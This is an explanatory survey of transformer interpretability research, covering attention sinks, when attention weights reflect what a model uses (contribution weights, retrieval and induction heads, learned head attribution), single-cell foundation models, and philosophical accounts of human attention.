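Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. In the example they plot, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly any when it attends to the start marker. Researchers call the latter case a *no-op*, a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

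*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains in some detail what keeps the first token's score high in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and every query includes a learned constant. The first feedforward layer turns the first position's vector into one with a few extremely large entries. These entries line up with the constant in the queries, which raises the first token's score for every query, whatever the words are.

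The researchers tested this on 300 pieces of ordinary text, mathematics and code. In most of the middle and later layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average of 0.563 of their attention weight. When the researchers blanked the first token's own vector, 99.7% of that weight remained. When they replaced its position vector with the second position's, only 3% remained. GPT-2's heads evidently respond to the token's position, and its identity makes almost no difference.

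Sinks must form differently in other models, because they also appear in models without the constant in the queries, models without feedforward parts and models without position vectors. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) reports that in several newer models, the activations changed two or three layers before the sink appeared, and editing the activations altered later sinks.

### A brake on mixing

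A sink gives an idle head somewhere to put its attention, but this doesn't explain why it would help a model to have three-quarters of its heads mostly idle. Barbero and colleagues argue that idleness protects the model from *over-mixing*. Every attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and after enough layers the vectors could become too similar for the model to distinguish the tokens. The risk is greater in deeper networks, which blend more often, and with longer texts, which give each token more to blend with.

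They derive a limit on how far a small change in token i's starting vector can alter token j's vector after L layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

C is the most that any layer can amplify a change, and each ᾱ is the sum of the heads' attention weights for one step of a route, plus a small term when a token passes information to itself. Attention to the start marker leaves less weight for the routes between other tokens, so sinks lower the limit. But because this is only an upper limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed when the token changes, experiments are needed to show whether sinks slow mixing in practice.

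Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the other tokens' vectors changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. That fits the argument, but removing the marker may disturb the model in other ways. They also trained small models of about 120 million parameters, some of which always had a start marker as the first token. Removing the marker from one of these cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised its prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model with a loss that high barely works, so its vectors could be unstable for many reasons.

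The training experiments are better evidence, since nothing is missing from the finished models. Small models that trained on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths, reached similar losses. Those that saw only 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces formed many. The Llama results also fit the explanation, with more sinks in larger models, but there are only three models and their training may have differed.

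The simpler no-op account could also predict the effect of text length. A longer text has more irrelevant tokens, each receiving a little weight, so a head needs a stronger sink to stay inactive. The two accounts are compatible, because an inactive head also doesn't mix information between tokens.

Other tokens can replace the start marker as the attention sink. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed marker, 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first, and the loss was about the same.

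### When a model needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention must form attention sinks to solve some tasks. In the task studied, each text has a start token without content, a series of tokens with random content, and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero.

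The proof works by contradiction. If the head gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output must be zero, that token's value vector must be close to zero. But at the trigger the head must output the average content of these same tokens, which it can't do if their value vectors are close to zero. Only the start token adds no content to that average, so only its value vector can be zero without causing an error there. A single-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore give the start token nearly all the weight at every position except the trigger.

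Ran-Milo also constructed a solution with no sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the weights can all be zero. As the theory predicts, small models trained on the task put nearly all the weight on the start token under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

For networks with several layers, however, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. This is much weaker than finding sinks in 78% of heads, and the theorem concerns a different task from predicting ordinary text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed sinks without making language modelling worse. In their experiments, sinks depended mostly on the size of the heads' vectors and the lengths of the training texts. They think sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words.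 They also found that changing how the network normalises its vectors could suppress the extremely large activations that often appear on the same tokens as sinks, without removing the sinks.

### Giving heads an off switch

If sinks exist to switch heads off, a model with a better switch should stop using them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate after each head:

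$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate multiplies the output entry by entry (⊙), so when the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model trained with different gates. It gives each version's average attention weight on the first token and its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

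| Gate | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every entry of a head's output | 0.048 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.073 | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 0.301 | 5.801 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 0.364 | 5.917 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 0.451 | 5.900 |

The most useful comparison is between the second row and the last. Both gates depend on the input and improve prediction, but the one that can't close leaves the sink almost intact. We'd expect this if the heads had been using the sink as an off switch. The gates that worked best were nearly closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116.

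Gated models also did better on texts beyond their training length. On RULER, a test of long-text skills, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. So sinks seem to do little harm at familiar lengths, but Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly to new lengths.

Commercial models now use related designs. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS adds to the softmax a learned score that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. The same paper finds that this effectively removes sinks from the input. However, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when a similar learned sink was tried, the first token still received a lot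 of weight in several heads, and the final design left the feature out.

Softmax may not be the whole explanation either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state through the text and has no softmax attention. The paper expresses Mamba's computation as an attention-like matrix, in which the first token's share grows in deeper layers. Ran-Milo had cited earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models, so the question is unsettled.

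### Weight and contribution

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales. They applied this correction to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Judging by weights alone, BERT seemed to attend heavily to its separator marker, but the corrected figures showed that the marker contributed little to the output. The marker's weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so when one was large the other tended to be small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

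The correction also showed that common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare words, though their attention weights were no lower. BERT apparently reduced the influence of words like *the* through their value vectors, a reduction that a heatmap of attention weights can't show.

But a vector's length leaves out its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, even though each looks important by itself. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore include direction in their *contribution weight*:

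$$c_j=\alpha_j\times\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\times\cos(o,v_j)$$

Here α_j is the attention weight on token j, v_j is its value vector after the head's output matrix, and o is the output. The cosine is 1 when v_j and o point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative.

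For example, an attention head might assign weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to three tokens whose value vectors are (−0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The weighted vectors are (−0.08, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.15). They add up to an output of (0.22, 0.15), which has a length of 0.266.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of weighted vector | Relative length of value | Cosine with output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
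| First | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.83 | −25% |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.30 | 7.51 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.15 | 11.27 | 0.56 | 32% |

The first token receives 80% of the attention weight, and its contribution slightly opposes the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction already ranks this token last, but it can't show that the token's contribution opposes the output.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 71% of the attention weight on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. Their table repeats these figures for a 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. In a 1B model, the first token received 63% of the weight and accounted for 24% of the contribution.

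Attention weights are more informative about the other tokens. For those tokens, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution, compared with only 8% for the first token. Weight multiplied by cosine accounted for 83% of the variation for the other tokens.

### Removing tokens

A contribution weight describes one layer's output, and a token could matter to that output without mattering to the model's final prediction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone checked this by removing tokens. They ranked the tokens in each head by attention weight, by two length-corrected versions of it, and by the absolute value of the contribution weight, then set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero throughout the network. If a ranking is faithful, this should do much harm only when the top tokens are removed, as in Kadem and Zheng's checks.

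The main test kept all sinks in place, because deleting them harms a model so badly that the damage would have obscured the comparison among meaningful words. A token counted as a sink if its vector pointed in almost the same direction as the start marker's.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), sinks protected | Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B | Contribution weights ranked tokens best at every removal rate |
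| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), sinks protected | The same four | Contribution weights again did best; DeepSeek-7B's attention curve had a different shape when top tokens went |
| MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande (question answering and reasoning), sinks protected | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy held up through more removals with contribution weights |
| Sinks open to removal | The same four | Removing the most-attended tokens made the models collapse at once; with contribution weights the decline was much smoother |

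Raw attention weights did worst overall in the main test, and adding direction improved the results most. So for ordinary words, contribution weights indicate influence better than raw attention weights do, at least in these models and on passages of up to 512 tokens.

The run that allowed sinks to be removed is harder to interpret. Cunningham and Muça Cirone say that attention weights wrongly identify sinks as the most critical tokens. Yet removing those tokens severely harmed the models' performance, which a removal test would normally count as evidence of strong influence. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, relies on several sinks, which most of the measures ranked low, and its performance fell early as the supposedly unimportant tokens were removed.

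A model can therefore need a token that adds very little to a layer's output. It makes sense to leave attention sinks out when identifying which words an answer was based on. But a test of which parts of the computation the model needs should include them, and their low contribution weights would understate their importance.

### Do sinks store attention or suppress information?

On the passive view, a sink takes up a head's surplus attention weight and adds almost nothing to its output. The short value vectors in BERT and in Gemma's apostrophe head support this, as do the gating results. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other tokens' value vectors, while those had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Many small weights on ordinary tokens would therefore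 add up to a drift in a shared direction, which the sink would counteract.

Their best evidence comes from shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the sink only absorbed attention weight, this should have made little difference, because the attention weights in a layer don't depend on that layer's values. When they removed the vector completely in one example, the weak head outputs all began to point in the direction shared by the ordinary tokens.

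The experiment rules out a purely passive sink in this model, but it doesn't establish that removing the first token's vector does harm because the vector opposes the others. That vector is nearly constant, and later layers may have learned to rely on it, in which case removing it would do harm whichever way it pointed. A more direct test would be to keep the vector's length but turn it at right angles to the others.

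Another of their arguments is weaker. They found that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all of the weight, and they attribute this to the opposing directions. In their model of the output's length, the shortest output comes at a sink weight of

$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2-2\gamma+a^2}$$

where a is the length of the sink's value vector, κ is the typical length of the other tokens' average, and γ is the dot product of the two. With κ = 1, a = 0.3 and a cosine of −0.2, the minimum is at 0.88. But with the vectors at right angles, so that γ = 0, it is at 0.92, which is also below one. A minimum below one would appear even if the sink opposed nothing.

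The three-token example shows how a sink can shorten the output in two ways at once. Without the first token, the other two would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output's length would be 1.68. A first token with 80% of the weight and a value of exactly zero would cut that to 0.34. Its actual value, which points against the second token, cuts it a little further, to 0.27. Nearly all of the reduction comes from absorbing weight, even though the opposition here is stronger than the average in Llama. The proportions may differ in real heads.

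Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer, so that its vector carried information about the input. Later tokens then gave less weight to it and more to the meaningful parts of the prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. This fits the idea that a token works best as an attention sink when it carries little information. However, the edit also changed the first token's key, which alone could have lowered its attention scores.

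## When do attention weights show what a model uses?

A head that puts most of its weight on a sink reveals little about which words mattered. But weights can be much more informative for heads whose function researchers have identified and tested, and the clearest examples are heads that copy.

### Heads that copy

An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied this in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". In outline, it takes three steps:

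1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds to Sally's vector the information that this token follows "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches that information in Sally's key, so "Sally" gets a large weight.
3. The head copies the identity of "Sally" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues worked with *features*, which are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognisable. They removed a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys for the token "Sally", in the 3 to 10% of heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit did not change the values in those heads, so it affected where the heads attended but not what they would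 have copied. The edit is therefore better evidence about the weights than deleting the word would be.

They think they had to edit so many heads because heads in later layers started attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to edit fewer than half as many. A researcher who ablates one head at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

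*Retrieval heads* do a similar job over long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them with a "needle in a haystack" test. They inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park (the needle) into a long, unrelated text, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They counted a token as copied by a head if the model was writing that token and the head's largest weight was on the same token in the needle. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied.

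Across about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only some retrieval heads masked, a model might retrieve only part of the information, such as the sandwich but not the park.

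The attention patterns also differed between successes and failures when nothing was masked. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. In other failures they attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model reported what was there.

Retrieval heads matter less when the answer isn't in the text. Wu and colleagues report two cases in which masking these heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% and 23.1%. Masking them made little difference when the model answered general-knowledge and mathematics questions directly, but it hurt performance substantially when the model first wrote out its reasoning and had to refer back to it.

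The retrieval score measures more than attention, because it also requires the attended token to appear in the output. A head that attends to the needle but passes on something other than a copy scores zero, so the score finds only one kind of useful head. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), for example, still uses it.

### Learning which heads to trust

Sorting through a thousand heads by hand isn't practical, and many of them have no obvious job. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used ablation to do the sorting automatically. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns how well each head's weights predict influence:

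1. The model writes responses to a set of prompts. For each head h and each part s of the context, AT2 records the attention that s receives while the model writes a given sentence. Call this a_h(s).
2. The researchers block a random half or so of the context, by stopping every head from attending to it, and compute how probable the original sentence now is. They do this 32 times with different random selections.
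3. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ_h and scores each part of the context:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

4. It adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the parts left in place correlates as closely as possible with the sentence's probability, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1.
5. For a new text, it reads the attention weights and applies the same coefficients, with no further ablation.

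Suppose a model had only two heads. Head A gives the first of two sentences a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives the first sentence 0.35 and the second 0.40. If ablation shows that head A's weights predict a sentence's influence well and head B's predict it poorly, AT2 might learn a coefficient of 2 for head A and 0.1 for head B. The first sentence would then score 1.21 and the second 0.27.

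In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was given a football report and listed the distances of a player's three field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

The researchers trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. They compared it with three alternatives on news summaries, question answering and the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. One test removed the five top-scoring parts of the text and measured how much less probable the response became. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing parts at random.

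| Method | Cost for each new text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Less than half of one run | – |
| Attention averaged over all heads | Needs only the weights | Consistently worse than AT2, and very poor for Phi-3.5-mini |
| Gradients | At least one backward pass | Consistently worse than AT2 |
| Fresh ablations for each text | 32 to 256 runs | About as good as AT2 |

AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from general instructions as with coefficients learned from the task itself, so the coefficients seem to describe the model more than the dataset. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved the model's answers to questions that required combining two passages.

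*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images, using regions of the picture in place of sentences. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The second column shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing regions. AttnLRP is a version of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes an output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

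| Method | Correlation | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Learned weights for each head | 0.72 | 0.024 |

Random scores do surprisingly well, probably because they are all positive and so correctly predict that removing more of the image does more harm. Averaged attention did only slightly better than random scores, at 0.40 or 0.41 in all four models tested. The learned method used the same attention weights and did nearly twice as well, so the weights contained most of the useful information, but averaging obscured it.

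Some fixed rules also beat averaging. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, took the largest weight that any head in a layer gave to a token and multiplied these across layers. On 350 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.601 for ranking the words of the correct answer highly, against 0.147 for attention rollout. On a removal test, which tests faithfulness as the ranking score does not, the method scored −0.118, close to AttnLRP's −0.126 and well ahead of rollout's −0.039 (lower is better).

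Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe three limits of AT2. One is that it adds up a separate score for each part of the context, so it misses interactions between parts, such as the redundancy between two sentences that give the same date.

Attention also contributes to the model's whole prediction, not specifically to the token that the sampling program picks. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 would probably attend to words relevant to both, though it writes only one of the two. In practice, fast implementations of attention also don't store the weights, so AT2 has to recompute them.

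### Moving the attention

If averaged attention showed what a model uses, shifting it should change the model's behaviour predictably. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which may help models carry information across a clause. The researchers added a constant of up to 2 to each of these tokens' attention scores, in every head and layer. Adding 2 multiplies the token's attention weight before normalisation by about 7.4.

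The average weight on these tokens then rose by 16 to 24% in relative terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. The results below are in percentage points on the paper's measure of how much context fades with distance.

| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse, by up to 5.0 points, but from only two runs |
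| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90, and about zero overall |

The paper concludes that average attention mostly reflects processing that happens elsewhere. On this view, a comma is useful because of the information its vector has gathered, and extra attention to the comma doesn't improve that information. In a related experiment, adding commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than adding random words. However, the random words were also added at random positions, so the difference could be due to placement rather than to the commas themselves.

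The evidence from moving attention is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also pushed every head in the same direction. If only a few heads do the useful work, as AT2's results suggest, pushing them all would also disturb the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence against averaged attention than against the weights of a well-chosen head.

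Another experiment hid a fact among three similar ones and checked whether the model ranked the right name highest. According to the paper, the rate at which attention fades doesn't predict success, and in a comparison of two models, the one whose attention faded faster did better. The paper's figures don't support the second claim. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA was right in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84.0% for OPT.

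The results within each model support the paper's view better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80 tokens, while its average attention fell. But the spacing between the facts also changed with the distance, which may explain some of the rise.

### Reading relations from attention maps

Researchers also use attention maps as evidence that a model represents a relation between two things. For instance, a head that links *Labradoodle* strongly to *dog* may seem to encode that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study such relations but rejected the method. The method assumes that the vector at each position still represents the original word in later layers, but they found that by the middle layers the vectors had become much less similar to the initial ones.

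They also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically sensible. This is the more damaging result, because it means that a map's sensible appearance isn't by itself evidence of a relation.

However, Abdelhalim and colleagues report both results without measurements, and judgments of what looks sensible vary from person to person. A word's vector can also change a lot and still encode which word it is. Retrieval heads couldn't copy words from a document if that information were lost before the layers where they operate.

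Biologists face a similar problem with *single-cell foundation models*, transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of cells, with genes in place of words. Many have read a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) tested whether these weights predict which genes change in activity when an experimenter turns another gene down.

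The table gives the main results for the model Geneformer on a leukaemia cell line (K562) and a retinal cell line (RPE1). The figures are AUROC, the chance that a gene that changed scores higher than one that didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between their activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
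| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple statistics about the second gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Some genes change easily no matter what the experimenter does to the cell. Three statistics computed without a neural network identify these genes, and adding attention to them gives no improvement. In the retinal cells, attention clearly outperformed correlation, but apparently only because it tracked those statistics more closely.

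Kendiukhov also ablated the heads whose weights best matched known regulatory links, and they were no more necessary than the others. Removing 50 of them, out of Geneformer's 324 heads, lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

A null result might mean that the test was too insensitive. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), addresses this with simulated cells in which one gene controls others. The same procedure detected the simulated links, improving AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. On real data, attention in Geneformer's later layers could also distinguish known direct targets of nine regulatory genes from other genes, with an average AUROC of 0.654 in one layer and 0.672 in another. So attention contains some information about gene regulation,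 but it doesn't help with this prediction.

The study mostly compares attention with what happens in cells rather than with what the model uses. Attention could show exactly which genes a model relied on and still predict experiments badly if the model relied on the wrong ones. The ablations are more relevant to what the model uses, and in them the weights were also a poor guide to importance.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues add in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) that attention is "output-agnostic", meaning that a head has the same weights for a cell whichever possible cell type you want to explain. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a chosen output. This method ranked known marker genes far higher than a ranking by gene activity did.

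They also studied pairs of similar blood cells that share two marker genes. The shared markers alone provided almost no evidence about which type a cell was, but they were informative when combined with other genes. AT2's separate scores would miss this kind of interaction.

### Tracing why a head attends

An attention weight shows that a query matched a key but not what they had in common. Kamath and colleagues recover this by splitting both into features. They use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. If the vector at the current position is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the vector at the attended position is a sum of features g_j with strengths b_j, the attention score before scaling is approximately

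$$\text{score}\approx\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^{\top}M\,g_j\right)$$

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the largest terms show why the score is high. (The full formula also has terms for constants and for whatever the features leave out.)

When the prompt used "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally", two separate matches led the heads to attend to "Sue". The "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the query matched the same feature in the key. Matches can also be looser. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an induction head for poetry that links *gleam* back to the end of a line ending in *dream*, partly through their shared sound.

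Such tracing can distinguish cases that look identical on a heatmap. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases some heads attend strongly from the colour to *banana*, but Kamath and colleagues found that they are different heads. "Concordance heads" attend when the colour fits the fruit, and "discordance heads" attend when it doesn't. An average over heads could show the same strong link to *banana* in both cases, even though the answers are opposite.

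They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to *banana* and the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that led the model to option B responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of "1945". Steering that feature down on B and up on another option changed the model's answer. A heatmap would have shown that the heads attended to B, but not why. To find out why, the researchers also measured how much each head contributed to downstream features, using the values as well as the weights. Contribution weights correct raw attention in a similar way.

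The method explains one token's score, but that token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers still have to look by hand for competing tokens whose scores were suppressed. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" feature came from, because too much of the activation fell outside the known features. Their evidence also comes from a handful of prompts in one model.

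Similar work now covers open models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds readable query and key features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the signals that earlier parts of a model produce and later heads respond to.

### When a weight is good evidence

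A large attention weight on a word is good evidence that the word influenced the answer if most of the following hold:

- **The head matters for this kind of task.** Removing it, together with any heads that can take over its job, should do more harm than removing the same number of random heads.
- **The head passes something on.** The weighted value vector should make a real contribution to the head's output, which rules out most sinks.
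- **The position still carries the word.** This is safer in early layers, or where the head visibly copies the word into the output.
- **The answer comes from the text.** If the model could answer without the document, a weight on the document says little.
- **The word isn't redundant.** The same fact shouldn't appear elsewhere in the text.

A retrieval head that attends to a name in a contract while the model writes that name meets nearly all of these conditions, but an average over all heads meets almost none if the model could have answered from memory. A combined score such as AT2's should be judged by whether it predicts the effects of ablations on texts that weren't used to fit it. When a single answer matters enough, the simplest check is to block the word and run the model again.

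## Is a transformer's attention anything like human attention or interest?

When a retrieval head copies a name from a contract, it gives the name a large weight and passes on information from it. A person copying the name by hand would look at it, and we would readily say they were attending to it. Whether the head or the whole model also attends depends on what attention is, and psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about that for well over a century.

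### What attention is supposed to be

Most discussions of attention, including Lindsay's, start with the psychologist William James, who claimed in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. He described it as the mind "taking possession", vividly and clearly, of one of several possible objects or lines of thought. He added that attention means withdrawing from some things to deal effectively with others, and that concentration of consciousness is essential to it.

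Later psychologists explained this selection by people's limited capacity to process information. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, cite Donald Broadbent, who proposed in 1958 that people can fully process only a little of what reaches their senses, so attention acts as a filter. Lindsay's definition of attention as the flexible control of limited resources belongs to the same tradition. For instance, vision is sharp only in the small central part of the retina, so people allocate a limited resource when they choose where to look. People can also attend to a place without looking at it. When they keep their eyes on a central point and a cue marks where a pattern will appear, they judge the pattern better there than in an unmarked place.

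The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, builds on James's idea of selecting something in order to deal with it. He defends a deliberately modest principle that if a subject selects something to guide a response, the subject is attending to it. His main evidence is the way psychologists design experiments. In one classic task, people hear different speech in each ear and repeat one of the two streams aloud. They can't do this correctly without selecting the right stream, so the experimenter knows which one they are attending to. Researchers have adapted such tasks to bees, which lack the neocortex that most research on primate attention examines.

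Denis Buehler objects that people can select without attending. People who spot one target in a rapid series of images often miss a second that follows shortly afterwards. Yet Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that during this brief period people could still tell which of two groups of circles had the larger average size. Wu replies that the experiment ruled out only *focused* attention. Joo and colleagues themselves wrote that people judge averages best when their attention is spread out.

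*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sebastian Watzl's account, in which attention organises the stream of consciousness by priority, with some contents at the centre and others at the edge.

Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, doubt that "attention" names a single thing. Psychologists use the word for ignoring distractions, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once and staying alert for a long time, and one set of mechanisms is unlikely to explain them all. Researchers also use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. It is circular to say that a driver noticed a cyclist "because of attention" if the only evidence of attention is that the driver noticed.

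Hommel and colleagues' third complaint is that the word "attention" suggests divisions that don't exist in the brain. For more than four decades, neuroscientists have argued over whether the posterior parietal cortex guides attention or reflects the intention to move, and no experiment has cleanly separated the two. They would drop the term as a name for a particular system and study specific selection processes instead.

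The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz has made a related criticism of the idea that attention is a mechanism. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, Wu (2025) agrees that this idea is often confused and useless, but blames researchers for calling so many different mechanisms "attention". He sees attention as "what we are trying to explain" rather than as an explanation.

People in machine learning do what these critics warn about. They call a weighted sum "attention" and then offer it as an explanation, saying, for example, that the model rejected the film because it attended to *waste*.

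### Weights, heads and whole models

The accounts give different verdicts on a transformer, and the verdicts also change with the part of it under discussion.

| Account | Single weight | Head | Whole model | The verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid focus | No | No | Only if it is conscious | Whether the model has experiences |
| Limited resource | No, it is only a share | To some extent | To some extent | Which resource is scarce |
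| Selection for action | No | Part of the means | Yes, if it is a subject | Whether the model is a subject and its selection is mental |
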